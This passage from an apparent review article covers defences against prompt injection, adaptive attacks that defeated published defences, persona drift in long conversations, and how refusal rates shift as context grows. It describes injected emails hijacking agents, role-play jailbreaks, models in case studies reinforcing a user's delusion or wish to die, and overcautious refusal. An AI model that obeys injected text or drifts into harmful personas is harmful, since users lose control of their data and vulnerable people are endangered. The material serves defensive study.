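The mail program labels Bob's message as data, so "forward" in his message now has a different embedding from "forward" in the request. Fine-tuning on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks, then teaches the model what the rotation means. The table gives the average share of injections that succeeded on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

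| Test set | Ordinary embeddings | Rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

Usefulness stayed about the same on most models, but the protection varied widely. On the last test set, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 8% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45% to 50% for Llama 2 7B.

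These experiments also bear on the previous section's question of whether models misidentify the source of injected text or identify it correctly and follow the text anyway. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text the embeddings of an instruction, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the embeddings do affect behaviour. In the Llama 3.1 8B version, a linear probe could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer on, yet 47% of the out-of-distribution StruQ injections still succeeded, compared with 51% for the ordinary version. This suggests that identifying the source is not enough to prevent injections, but the evidence is not conclusive because the probe used different texts from the attacks.

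A mark that shows where text came from may fade as the text passes through the network. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) add the mark again at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 400,000 extra parameters, or 0.005% of the total. Automatically optimised attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than with earlier ways of marking the source, and the model lost little usefulness. In these tests, the attacker tried only to make the model print a fixed word.

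*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) defends against prompt injection by changing how the model computes attention. It adds a learned number b to each attention score, which depends on the source of the token doing the reading and the source of the token being read. A b of −3, for example, would cut a token's attention weight relative to other tokens to about 5% of its former value. Training makes b strongly negative where the assistant's text attends to outside content, such as an email, and leaves it near zero where that text attends to the user's messages.

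Zhang and colleagues report that attacks from four sets of injections almost never succeeded, that the defence was robust to attackers with full access to the model, and that the defended model followed general instructions about as well as the original. No independent group has yet confirmed the result. General instruction-following also doesn't fully measure whether the defence makes the assistant less useful, because the assistant must still read an email closely enough to find the time of a meeting.

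Source marking works only if the software labels text correctly. That is easy when a mail tool fetches a message, but if the user pastes the same message into the chat, it carries the user's label. The assistant's own notes can also hide the source of an instruction. If the assistant summarises an email and repeats a malicious instruction from it, the summary carries the assistant's label. Agents that compact their context write summaries routinely.

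### Restricting the system

A third approach accepts that the model may be fooled and limits the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which would handle the mail example as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's latest message, extracts the suggested time and sends Bob an acceptance.
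2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the time.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

The instruction to forward the inbox reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, and the program has no forwarding step. An attacker could still try to change a value the program uses. If the program took the recipient's address from the email, for instance, the interpreter would record that the address came from an untrusted source, and the policy could block the call.

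According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injections, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as modest and its protection as much stronger than that of simpler defences, such as limiting which tools the agent can use. According to the same paper, the loss should shrink as models get better at planning.

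Better planning will not help with every request, however. If the user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in Bob's email, no planner can write the program before the email is read. The assistant must either refuse or let untrusted text determine its actions.

CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects content. The quarantined model might return eleven o'clock instead of ten, and the assistant would accept a meeting at the wrong time. The attack in the previous section's example, where a museum page tells assistants to recommend the café, requires only a sentence in the summary and no tool call.

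### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Most of the figures above come from fixed test sets, in which researchers collect a list of attacks and run each defence against it. Let q(x) be the probability that attack x succeeds. A test with m attacks then measures the average:

[q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₘ)] / m

Training a model on known prompt injections can bring their average success rate close to zero while some other wording still works almost every time. A determined attacker looks for the wording most likely to succeed, which may not be among the known attacks.

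In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, adaptive |
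|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

Filters that try to detect injections did little better. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let through 71% of adaptive attacks. Human attackers were more effective than automated ones. Participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively broke every defence they faced, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases.

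These rates do not predict how often a stranger's email would hijack a real assistant. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a filter's confidence score, which a stranger would rarely have. They still consider filters worth using against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences separates planning from reading as CaMeL does, so the study is evidence against training, prompting and filtering but leaves the system-level approach largely untested.

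The results cast doubt on the figures for source marking. The main tests of rotated embeddings used fixed attacks. Kariyappa and Suh optimised attacks against their models, but they used gradient-based methods, which Nasr and colleagues consider less reliable than methods that work directly on the text.

Nasr and colleagues concluded from earlier research on image classifiers that training produces real robustness only when it includes attacks optimised against the current model. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and then paid 127 people to attack it, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, a large improvement but still far from the perfect score on the fixed set of injections. The tasks tested how the model handles conflicting instructions, for example when it has to protect a password,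 so the figures do not directly measure how safe a mail agent would be.

The same experiments show that a fixed test can also understate a defence's value. On these tests, having a second copy of the trained model check its answers helped little and somewhat reduced capability. But against the human attackers, this check cut the share of broken tasks from 11.7% to 7.1%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that kept revising its approach. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret in their instructions, and the first two models did so within ten rounds. Newer models have since replaced all three.

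The only defence that did not fail was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a known secret is the easiest thing for such a check to protect. A mail assistant would need a rule to distinguish private messages it may send from those it may not, and that distinction usually depends on what the user wants.

### What a low success rate means

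A success rate has little meaning without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
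| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The people who attacked the trained GPT-5-Mini made about 52 attempts per task and succeeded 0.4% of the time per attempt. If those attempts had been independent, they would have broken about 19% of tasks, but they broke 11.7%. A likely reason is that they broke some tasks repeatedly and most tasks never. For the original model, the same calculation gives 39%, which is closer to the actual 36.2%.

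Attackers can also send one message to many people. If an injection works on 1% of email assistants and reaches 100,000 of them, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 1,000.

Security specialists judge success rates more harshly than machine-learning researchers often do. In May 2025, Willison discussed Anthropic's published results from testing Claude Opus 4 on about 600 injection scenarios. The model resisted 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with additional safeguards. He objected that one attack in ten still got through, and wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade". The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had resisted 74% without safeguards, so newer models were not always safer. Both models are now several generations old.

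### Can the problem be solved?

The strongest negative claim comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers. They argue that a model which processes instructions and data through the same representations can never guarantee perfect protection. Part of the argument concerns how well anything could recover the source of a text from those representations. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

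½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of the two kinds of text. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even an ideal classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Another part of the argument is that an attacker can phrase one request in endlessly many ways, while training can cover only a finite number of them.

For single words, the overlap is obvious, because "the" has the same embedding everywhere. But a model can also use the surrounding text and the role tags, and Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that its internal states in context overlap too. Source marking is designed to remove that overlap, and the probe results for rotated embeddings suggest that it can come close. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it would allow a model that fails once in a billion attempts, which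 most users would accept. It explicitly exempts systems in which outside software decides which tools may run, which is the kind of protection CaMeL offers.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

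Developers have been more hopeful about training, though not about a complete solution. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues were confident that much more training data would bring large improvements, but left open whether models could become robust enough for high-stakes agents. Guo and colleagues see promise in using more computing power to train attackers and defenders against each other. Writing about the agent in its Atlas browser in December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

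Other researchers think developers are training the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues expect an endless cycle of attacks and patches unless models learn to identify the real source of a text. Zhang and colleagues believe a changed architecture can give them this ability. Their case would be much stronger if independent attackers, like those who broke the 12 earlier defences, failed against a large model built this way.

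For now, the evidence supports relying on restrictions for any action that could do serious harm if it went wrong, and on training to make attacks succeed less often. If a user asks a mail assistant to reply to Bob, and the assistant can write only to Bob, then no email can persuade it to forward the inbox to a stranger. This works because the user's request already determines the recipient. When a user asks the assistant to deal with the whole inbox, the user wants the emails to determine some of its actions, and no published defence has yet made that safe against a persistent attacker.

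## Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's departure from its intended character, and it can occur without an attacker. Researchers have used the term for changes in tone, instruction-following and values, some of which matter much more than others.

Suppose a supermarket runs a recipe assistant and instructs it to give all quantities in grams. Two hours into a conversation, the assistant might say it loves garlic, which is a change of tone. It might start giving quantities in cups, which is a failure to follow instructions. Or it might praise a user's plan to stop eating for two weeks, which is a change in the values its answers express. The change of tone would bother few users, but praising the plan could do serious harm. Evidence that a model has changed in one of these ways is not evidence that it will change in another.

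### Instruction drift

The best-known early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measured instruction-following by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the context. For instance, one prompt might ask for joyful replies and the other for replies in French.

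After eight rounds, the researchers went back through the conversation, replaced the simulated user's message at each round with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the other copy answer it. A short program then scored each answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the probability that it was in French. The benchmark contains 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice responses.

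In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, the scores fell gradually over the eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages, not the instruction itself.

Both models in the study, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, and most of the instructions had little to do with safety. The study matters today mainly for its explanation of drift, which later papers still cite.

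### Attention decay

One explanation for persona drift is that a token can gain attention only if others lose it. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens and every token in the context gets equal attention. The prompt receives 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000. If the prompt's influence depends on its share of attention, that influence should weaken as the conversation grows.

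Li and colleagues tracked this share in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly flat while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the scores were equal, the share would instead fall a little with every new token, whoever wrote it.

They explain the steps with a simplified mathematical model of a transformer. In this model, a chatbot's replies stay close to the system prompt in the network's internal representations, while a user's messages add directions that the prompt does not contain. The prompt would then lose attention because the new text differs from it, not just because there is more text.

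The researchers acknowledge that these measurements show only that attention decay and instruction drift occur together. They also tried raising the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k at one half, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. This kept Llama 2 70B closer to its instructions but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in that score, it kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt during the conversation did.

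That result fits the decay hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. Decay also doesn't explain why the chatbot took on its partner's instruction. A chatbot that had only lost the instruction to speak French should have gone back to ordinary English without becoming especially joyful.

### The Assistant Axis

Post-training gives a model a default character that it takes on even without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

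The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A second language model judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not express it. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a single list of numbers for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers.

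In all three models, the main difference among the roles separated reviewers and consultants from characters such as bards and ghosts. The default assistant lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction:

Assistant Axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all fully played roles)

The projection of an answer's activations onto this direction measures how close the model is to its default character. To check that the direction also influences behaviour, the researchers steered the models along it. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a sinister role.

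### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues next simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and the model under test had no system prompt. All three tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved far from it when the user worked through emotional troubles or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. The pattern was the same regardless of which model played the user.

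A model stayed in its default character when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. It drifted when they pressed it to reflect on its own workings, asked what it experiences, demanded a particular literary voice or disclosed something painful. The context had no system prompt, so a diluted instruction cannot explain the drift.

The word "drift" may be slightly misleading. The researchers conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The conversation history still matters indirectly, because a user's next message depends on the replies so far, and a model that encourages a user's strange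 idea is likely to receive a stranger one.

One of their case studies shows how easily the movement can reverse. A jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen then answered a series of unethical requests. When the user moved on to practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the model's position returned to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, even though its weights had not changed and the jailbreak was still in the context.

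### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default character makes harm more likely. They built 2,750 opening turns from the 275 roles and ten unrelated questions, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more harmful answers followed, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation.

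A model that leaves its default assistant character may behave badly, but whether it does depends largely on the character it adopts instead. A demon persona and an angel persona were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models close to the assistant very rarely gave any harmful answers.

The researchers also wrote longer conversations with simulated vulnerable users. In one, a user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that family members were worried. The model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama presented its relationship with a distressed user as special and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models moved away from the assistant end as the conversations went on. These examples are disturbing, but they are individual cases that the researchers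 set out to produce.

### Limiting the activations

If harm becomes more likely far from the assistant end, software could stop the activations from going there. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along v. If τ is 10 and the current position is 4, the formula adds 6 units of v to bring the position up to 10. If the position is already 12, the formula changes nothing. Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token, even those that don't need correcting.

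The best settings applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the replayed case studies, Qwen stopped reinforcing the user's delusion, and Llama detected the signs of a crisis.

The jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, so after a 60% cut, more than a quarter of attempts would still succeed. The researchers also chose the settings by comparing many combinations on the same kinds of test, which may make the result look better than it is. None of the four benchmarks measured fiction or role-play, where a user wants the model to leave its default character, so the method could make the model worse at them and these tests would not show it. The method also requires access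 to the model's internals, and nobody has published a test on a frontier model or on one trained to reason at length.

### Long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues found little persona drift in simulated coding help, but real programming sessions with an agent last much longer than 15 turns. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns from 29 volunteers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI.

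Asking an agent about itself in the middle of a session would alter the session, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, added a question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The main questions were about the agent as a programmer, such as which programming language it likes best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0, for one that simply declares a love of Python, to 3, for one that denies having preferences.

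For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the real session moved the model away from the standard assistant tone. They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of the models. It varied widely among models from the same company, and training for long reasoning did not predict it.

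The table shows when the gap appeared in four Claude models. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

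For three of the models, most of the gap appeared within the first 25 steps of a session that ran to more than 9,000. Opus 4.1 looks stable, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall.

### Why simple decay does not fit

Ding and colleagues found that filler caused less drift than real text of the same length, and that drift did not grow with the session. Neither result is what we would expect if drift came from dilution alone. Across the 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Most of these tests used a fixed amount of text from each session, about 30,000 characters, which would hide any effect of growing length. But when the researchers repeated the test with the full text, the gap changed by only 0.01 points from beginning to end.

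Compaction did not reliably reset the gap either. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for counting a change. As described earlier, compaction can drop an operator's rules, but a summary of a programming session still reads like programming work, which may be enough to maintain the tone.

The most informative test replaced the real session with an unrelated one, or with the same session in shuffled order. Both shifted the model's tone about as much as the original did. So the tone depends on the kind of text in the context, and hardly at all on the history of the session.

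These results don't rule out a more complicated version of attention decay, since real text probably draws more attention than filler does. But they fit better with the idea that a model infers from the context what kind of speaker it should be. A few exchanges may be enough for the model to infer this, so later text of the same kind changes little. The coin-flip experiments described earlier also support this idea, because models that discount old evidence eventually stop accumulating it.

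### How much the scores can bear

The 23-model comparison depends on a single main session in which Claude wrote the assistant's turns. For other companies' models, the test therefore measures how they react to another model's transcript, not how their own behaviour changes over a session. Two further sessions, one of manuscript writing and one of document work, gave similar results, but only on Claude models.

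The grading is another weakness. When GPT-5 graded 190 of the same answers, it gave the same score as Sonnet 61% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.42. The two graders agreed on the average gap in that sample, but not across the 57 sessions, where the average gap was 0.17 points using Sonnet's scores and close to zero using the combined scores of Sonnet and a GPT model.

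Ding and colleagues rely more on comparisons between models than on the size of the gap, because the ranking was more stable. All five families of grader found larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. They also measured simple features of the answers without a grader, such as length and the number of hedging phrases, and found the same broad shift in the main session. Some newer models still show the effect. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

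### Reminders and anchors

If recent text has the most influence, a short reminder should undo much of the drift. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It consists of a statement that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a one-line answer to a programming request. On Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the score was still close to 2.91 about 100 messages later.

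This result is not very impressive, because the anchor nearly gives the answer that earns full marks. Stating the same instruction twice, without the demonstration, scored slightly higher, at 2.99. Unrelated exchanges of the same shape, such as unit conversions, raised the score to about 2, so any brief, disciplined exchange provides some of the benefit. In a separate test of strict output formats, the anchor raised the pass rate from 82% to 90%, and the unit conversions raised it to 89%.

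The identity reminder worked better in a recent user turn than in the system prompt on all four Claude models that the researchers compared. On Sonnet 4.5, it scored 3.00 in the user turn and 2.57 in the system prompt.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied when operators should send reminders, using simulated students, which other researchers use to test teaching software. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four language models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average score began at 26 to 28 in every condition and fell to 7.6 without reminders.

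| Text added during the conversation | When | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift was detected | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student | When drift was detected | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | When drift was detected | 18.9 | 87% |

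Intervening only after detecting drift had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. By the time the monitor detected a change, the model had already drifted from its persona, and the monitor intervened about as often as the schedule did, or more often. Monitoring was much more useful for deciding what the instructions should say. Even the tailored instructions only slowed the decline, and Leins and colleagues did not test them on a fixed schedule.

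In this experiment the model drifted from a character that the prompt had assigned, whereas in the previous studies it drifted from the default assistant. Leins and colleagues left out the default persona because earlier work had found negligible drift there. The software deleted each reminder after one reply. On the fixed schedules, the symptoms held roughly steady when a reminder was present and fell by about five points over each interval without one. Some of that difference reflects the steep early decline before any reminders, but the pattern is what one would expect if behaviour follows the text currently in the window.

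### Models in conversation with each other

A human user keeps adding new material to a conversation. When two models talk to each other, each reads mostly text written by models, and the conversation may settle into a pattern that depends more on the models than on the topic. Researchers call such a pattern an attractor state.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for each topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies fell in a separate region from those of other models. This also happened when the copies had no sides to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

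They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner:

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints that models A and B reach when each talks to itself, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B. A value of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it has moved the whole distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. Models talking to Claude Haiku also began to comment on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku habitually does.

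This resembles the 2024 self-chats, in which a chatbot picked up its partner's instruction. The effect would be a concern in multi-agent systems, where one model's habits could spread to others that never received the same training. But the formula describes only part of what happened, because the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner. Opinions changed less predictably than style. Several models softened their assigned position, GPT models sometimes reversed it, and Grok 4.1 kept to an extreme one throughout.

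The best-known attractor appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy replies a little more warmly than the other did, which strengthens the context for the next reply, so no single message has to push the model very far.

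### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, is one explanation for most of these findings. In this model, as in the mixture of personas described earlier, the assistant is one of many characters that a network learns to write in pretraining. Post-training selects and refines that character, but the context can still bring out the others.

At least part of the assistant's character exists before a network is trained to be an assistant. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Lu and colleagues, who took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the versions that had only been pretrained. When those models completed the phrase "My job is to", steering towards the assistant end made them describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often.

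This may also explain why emotional and philosophical conversations cause the most drift. According to Ko and Geiping, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers never fully specified the assistant, so the network fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. Books and websites contain many scenes with devoted confidants and machines that become conscious. A user who writes like the other character in such a scene makes the model more likely to play one of these roles, which a request for a checklist is unlikely to do.

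The account's weakness is that almost any change of behaviour can count as a change of character after the fact. One experiment also fits the account poorly. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. This restored its position on the axis but not its answers, whose score fell slightly. The change of tone in coding sessions may therefore have little to do with the axis. However, the researchers steered in only one layer, and Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful.

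A harder test would predict a model's behavior in advance. If a long conversation has given a model the persona of a devoted friend, the model should also show other traits that devoted friends have in the training text, such as taking the user's side in a quarrel, even when the conversation contains no examples of them. These traits would distinguish a change in persona from simple copying of the user's warm tone, which would not produce them.

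### Is it only style?

A sceptic could say that most of this research has measured only the style of models' answers. An agent that names Python as its favourite language has not endangered anyone, and *CONTEXTECHO* scores a denial of preferences as ideal, which not every developer would. The same models still identified themselves as AI and answered simple factual questions correctly. Ding and colleagues say that they measure the tone of the answers and make no claim about a hidden change of identity.

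The objection is largely right for that study, but more than tone changed. When the researchers asked for a single line of code with no introduction, four Claude models typically wrote between 1.5 and 10 times as much after a real session as after filler, and broke the rule more often. Opus 4.1 wrote at least seven times as much, though its tone barely changed. A model can evidently keep its tone and still follow instructions less well, so a test of tone would miss some failures that matter to the people who use its output. Newer models did better on strict formats.

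The objection is weakest for emotional conversations, because encouraging a delusion or a wish to die is not a matter of style. Evidence of how often this happens is missing. Lu and colleagues showed that some conversations move models away from the default assistant without any instruction to do so. They also showed that models far from the default give more harmful answers, but in that experiment a prompt had told the models which character to play. Only the case studies link uninstructed drift to harmful answers, and they involve simulated users and few conversations.

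Copying a context and questioning the copy could test whether emotional conversations make a model less safe. Researchers would take long emotional conversations from consenting users, copy them at several points and add requests that a safe assistant should refuse or handle with care. They would then compare the answers with those given after equally long conversations about cooking or travel. If the emotional conversations led to more harmful answers, persona drift would be a safety problem even when nobody asks the model to play a role. Until someone runs that test, an agent's preference for Python is a poor guide to its safety, but the case studies justify closely monitoring how models behave with distressed users.

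## How refusals change as the context grows

A long context can change how often a model refuses, even when nothing in it is hostile. In one experiment, as padding filled the context window, one model refused more harmful tasks and another refused fewer. Such changes are hard to interpret because a model that has lost track of its task may stop refusing without becoming more dangerous.

### Padding an agent's context

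Hadeliya and colleagues ran that experiment in 2025 with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents in categories such as fraud and disinformation. The benchmark also contains harmless tasks that need similar tools. The tools are not real, so one might only simulate posting on a social network. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, in which the prompt lists the steps and names the first tool to call. This made failures more likely to come from the length of the context than from the difficulty of the task.

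They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, of four kinds:

- random tokens
- fiction with no connection to the task
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on the task's general subject
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The researchers used a language model to judge whether the agent had refused and a rubric to score how much of the task it had completed. The table shows the results as they placed more and more random tokens after the task.

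| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Completion of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of its window | fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | very high at every length, up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

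Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures for Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. In the abstract it is about 10%, but they write in the results section that it was half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell in both accounts, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

In a further test at 800,000 tokens, or 80% of its context window, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, and its performance was even worse. Its refusal rate therefore rose and then fell as the context grew, so a test at one length could not have predicted the rate at another.

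The study covered only four models, none from the Claude family. The researchers reached the models through commercial services that may run their own safety filters, so some refusals may have come from the filters rather than the models. They also used a different judge for GPT-5 than for the other three models, with a stricter definition of refusal.

### Refusing, failing and complying

An agent can refuse a harmful task, complete it, or do neither. Doing neither becomes common when a model loses track of its task, and the refusal rate alone is then misleading. The numbers in this table are invented to show the problem.

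| Hypothetical case | Refuses harmful task | Completes harmful task | Does neither | Completes harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 80% | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Long context, refusals lost | 20% | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Long context, task lost | 20% | 4% | 76% | 5% |
| Long context, refuses nearly everything | 95% | 4% | 1% | 16% |

The refusal rate falls to 20% both when the model stops refusing harmful requests and when it can no longer do the task, but only the first change makes it more dangerous. An incapable model and an overcautious one have the same low rate of harmful completion. Telling all four cases apart requires the refusal rate, the harmful completion rate and the harmless completion rate.

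The three measures are linked. If a model is equally competent at harmful and harmless tasks, then roughly

harmful completion = (1 − refusal rate) × competence

For GPT-4.1-nano, the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, and its completion of harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. The formula predicts that its completion of harmful tasks should fall to (0.60 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.80), or about 32% of the original level. This is close to the threefold fall that Hadeliya and colleagues report, though the match is only approximate because the rubric gives partial credit and some of the failures on harmless tasks may have been refusals. The match suggests that the model did less harm at 200,000 tokens partly because it refused more and partly because it had become worse at tasks in general.

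At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast seems to have lost track of the task, since it refused less but could no longer complete even harmless work. The range between about 5,000 and 50,000 tokens would be more worrying, because its refusals had started to fall and its competence had not yet collapsed, but its completion of harmful tasks stayed near the starting level. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to a real loss of safety. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it completed slightly more of the harmful tasks, while its refusals dipped and its performance on harmless tasks mostly held up.

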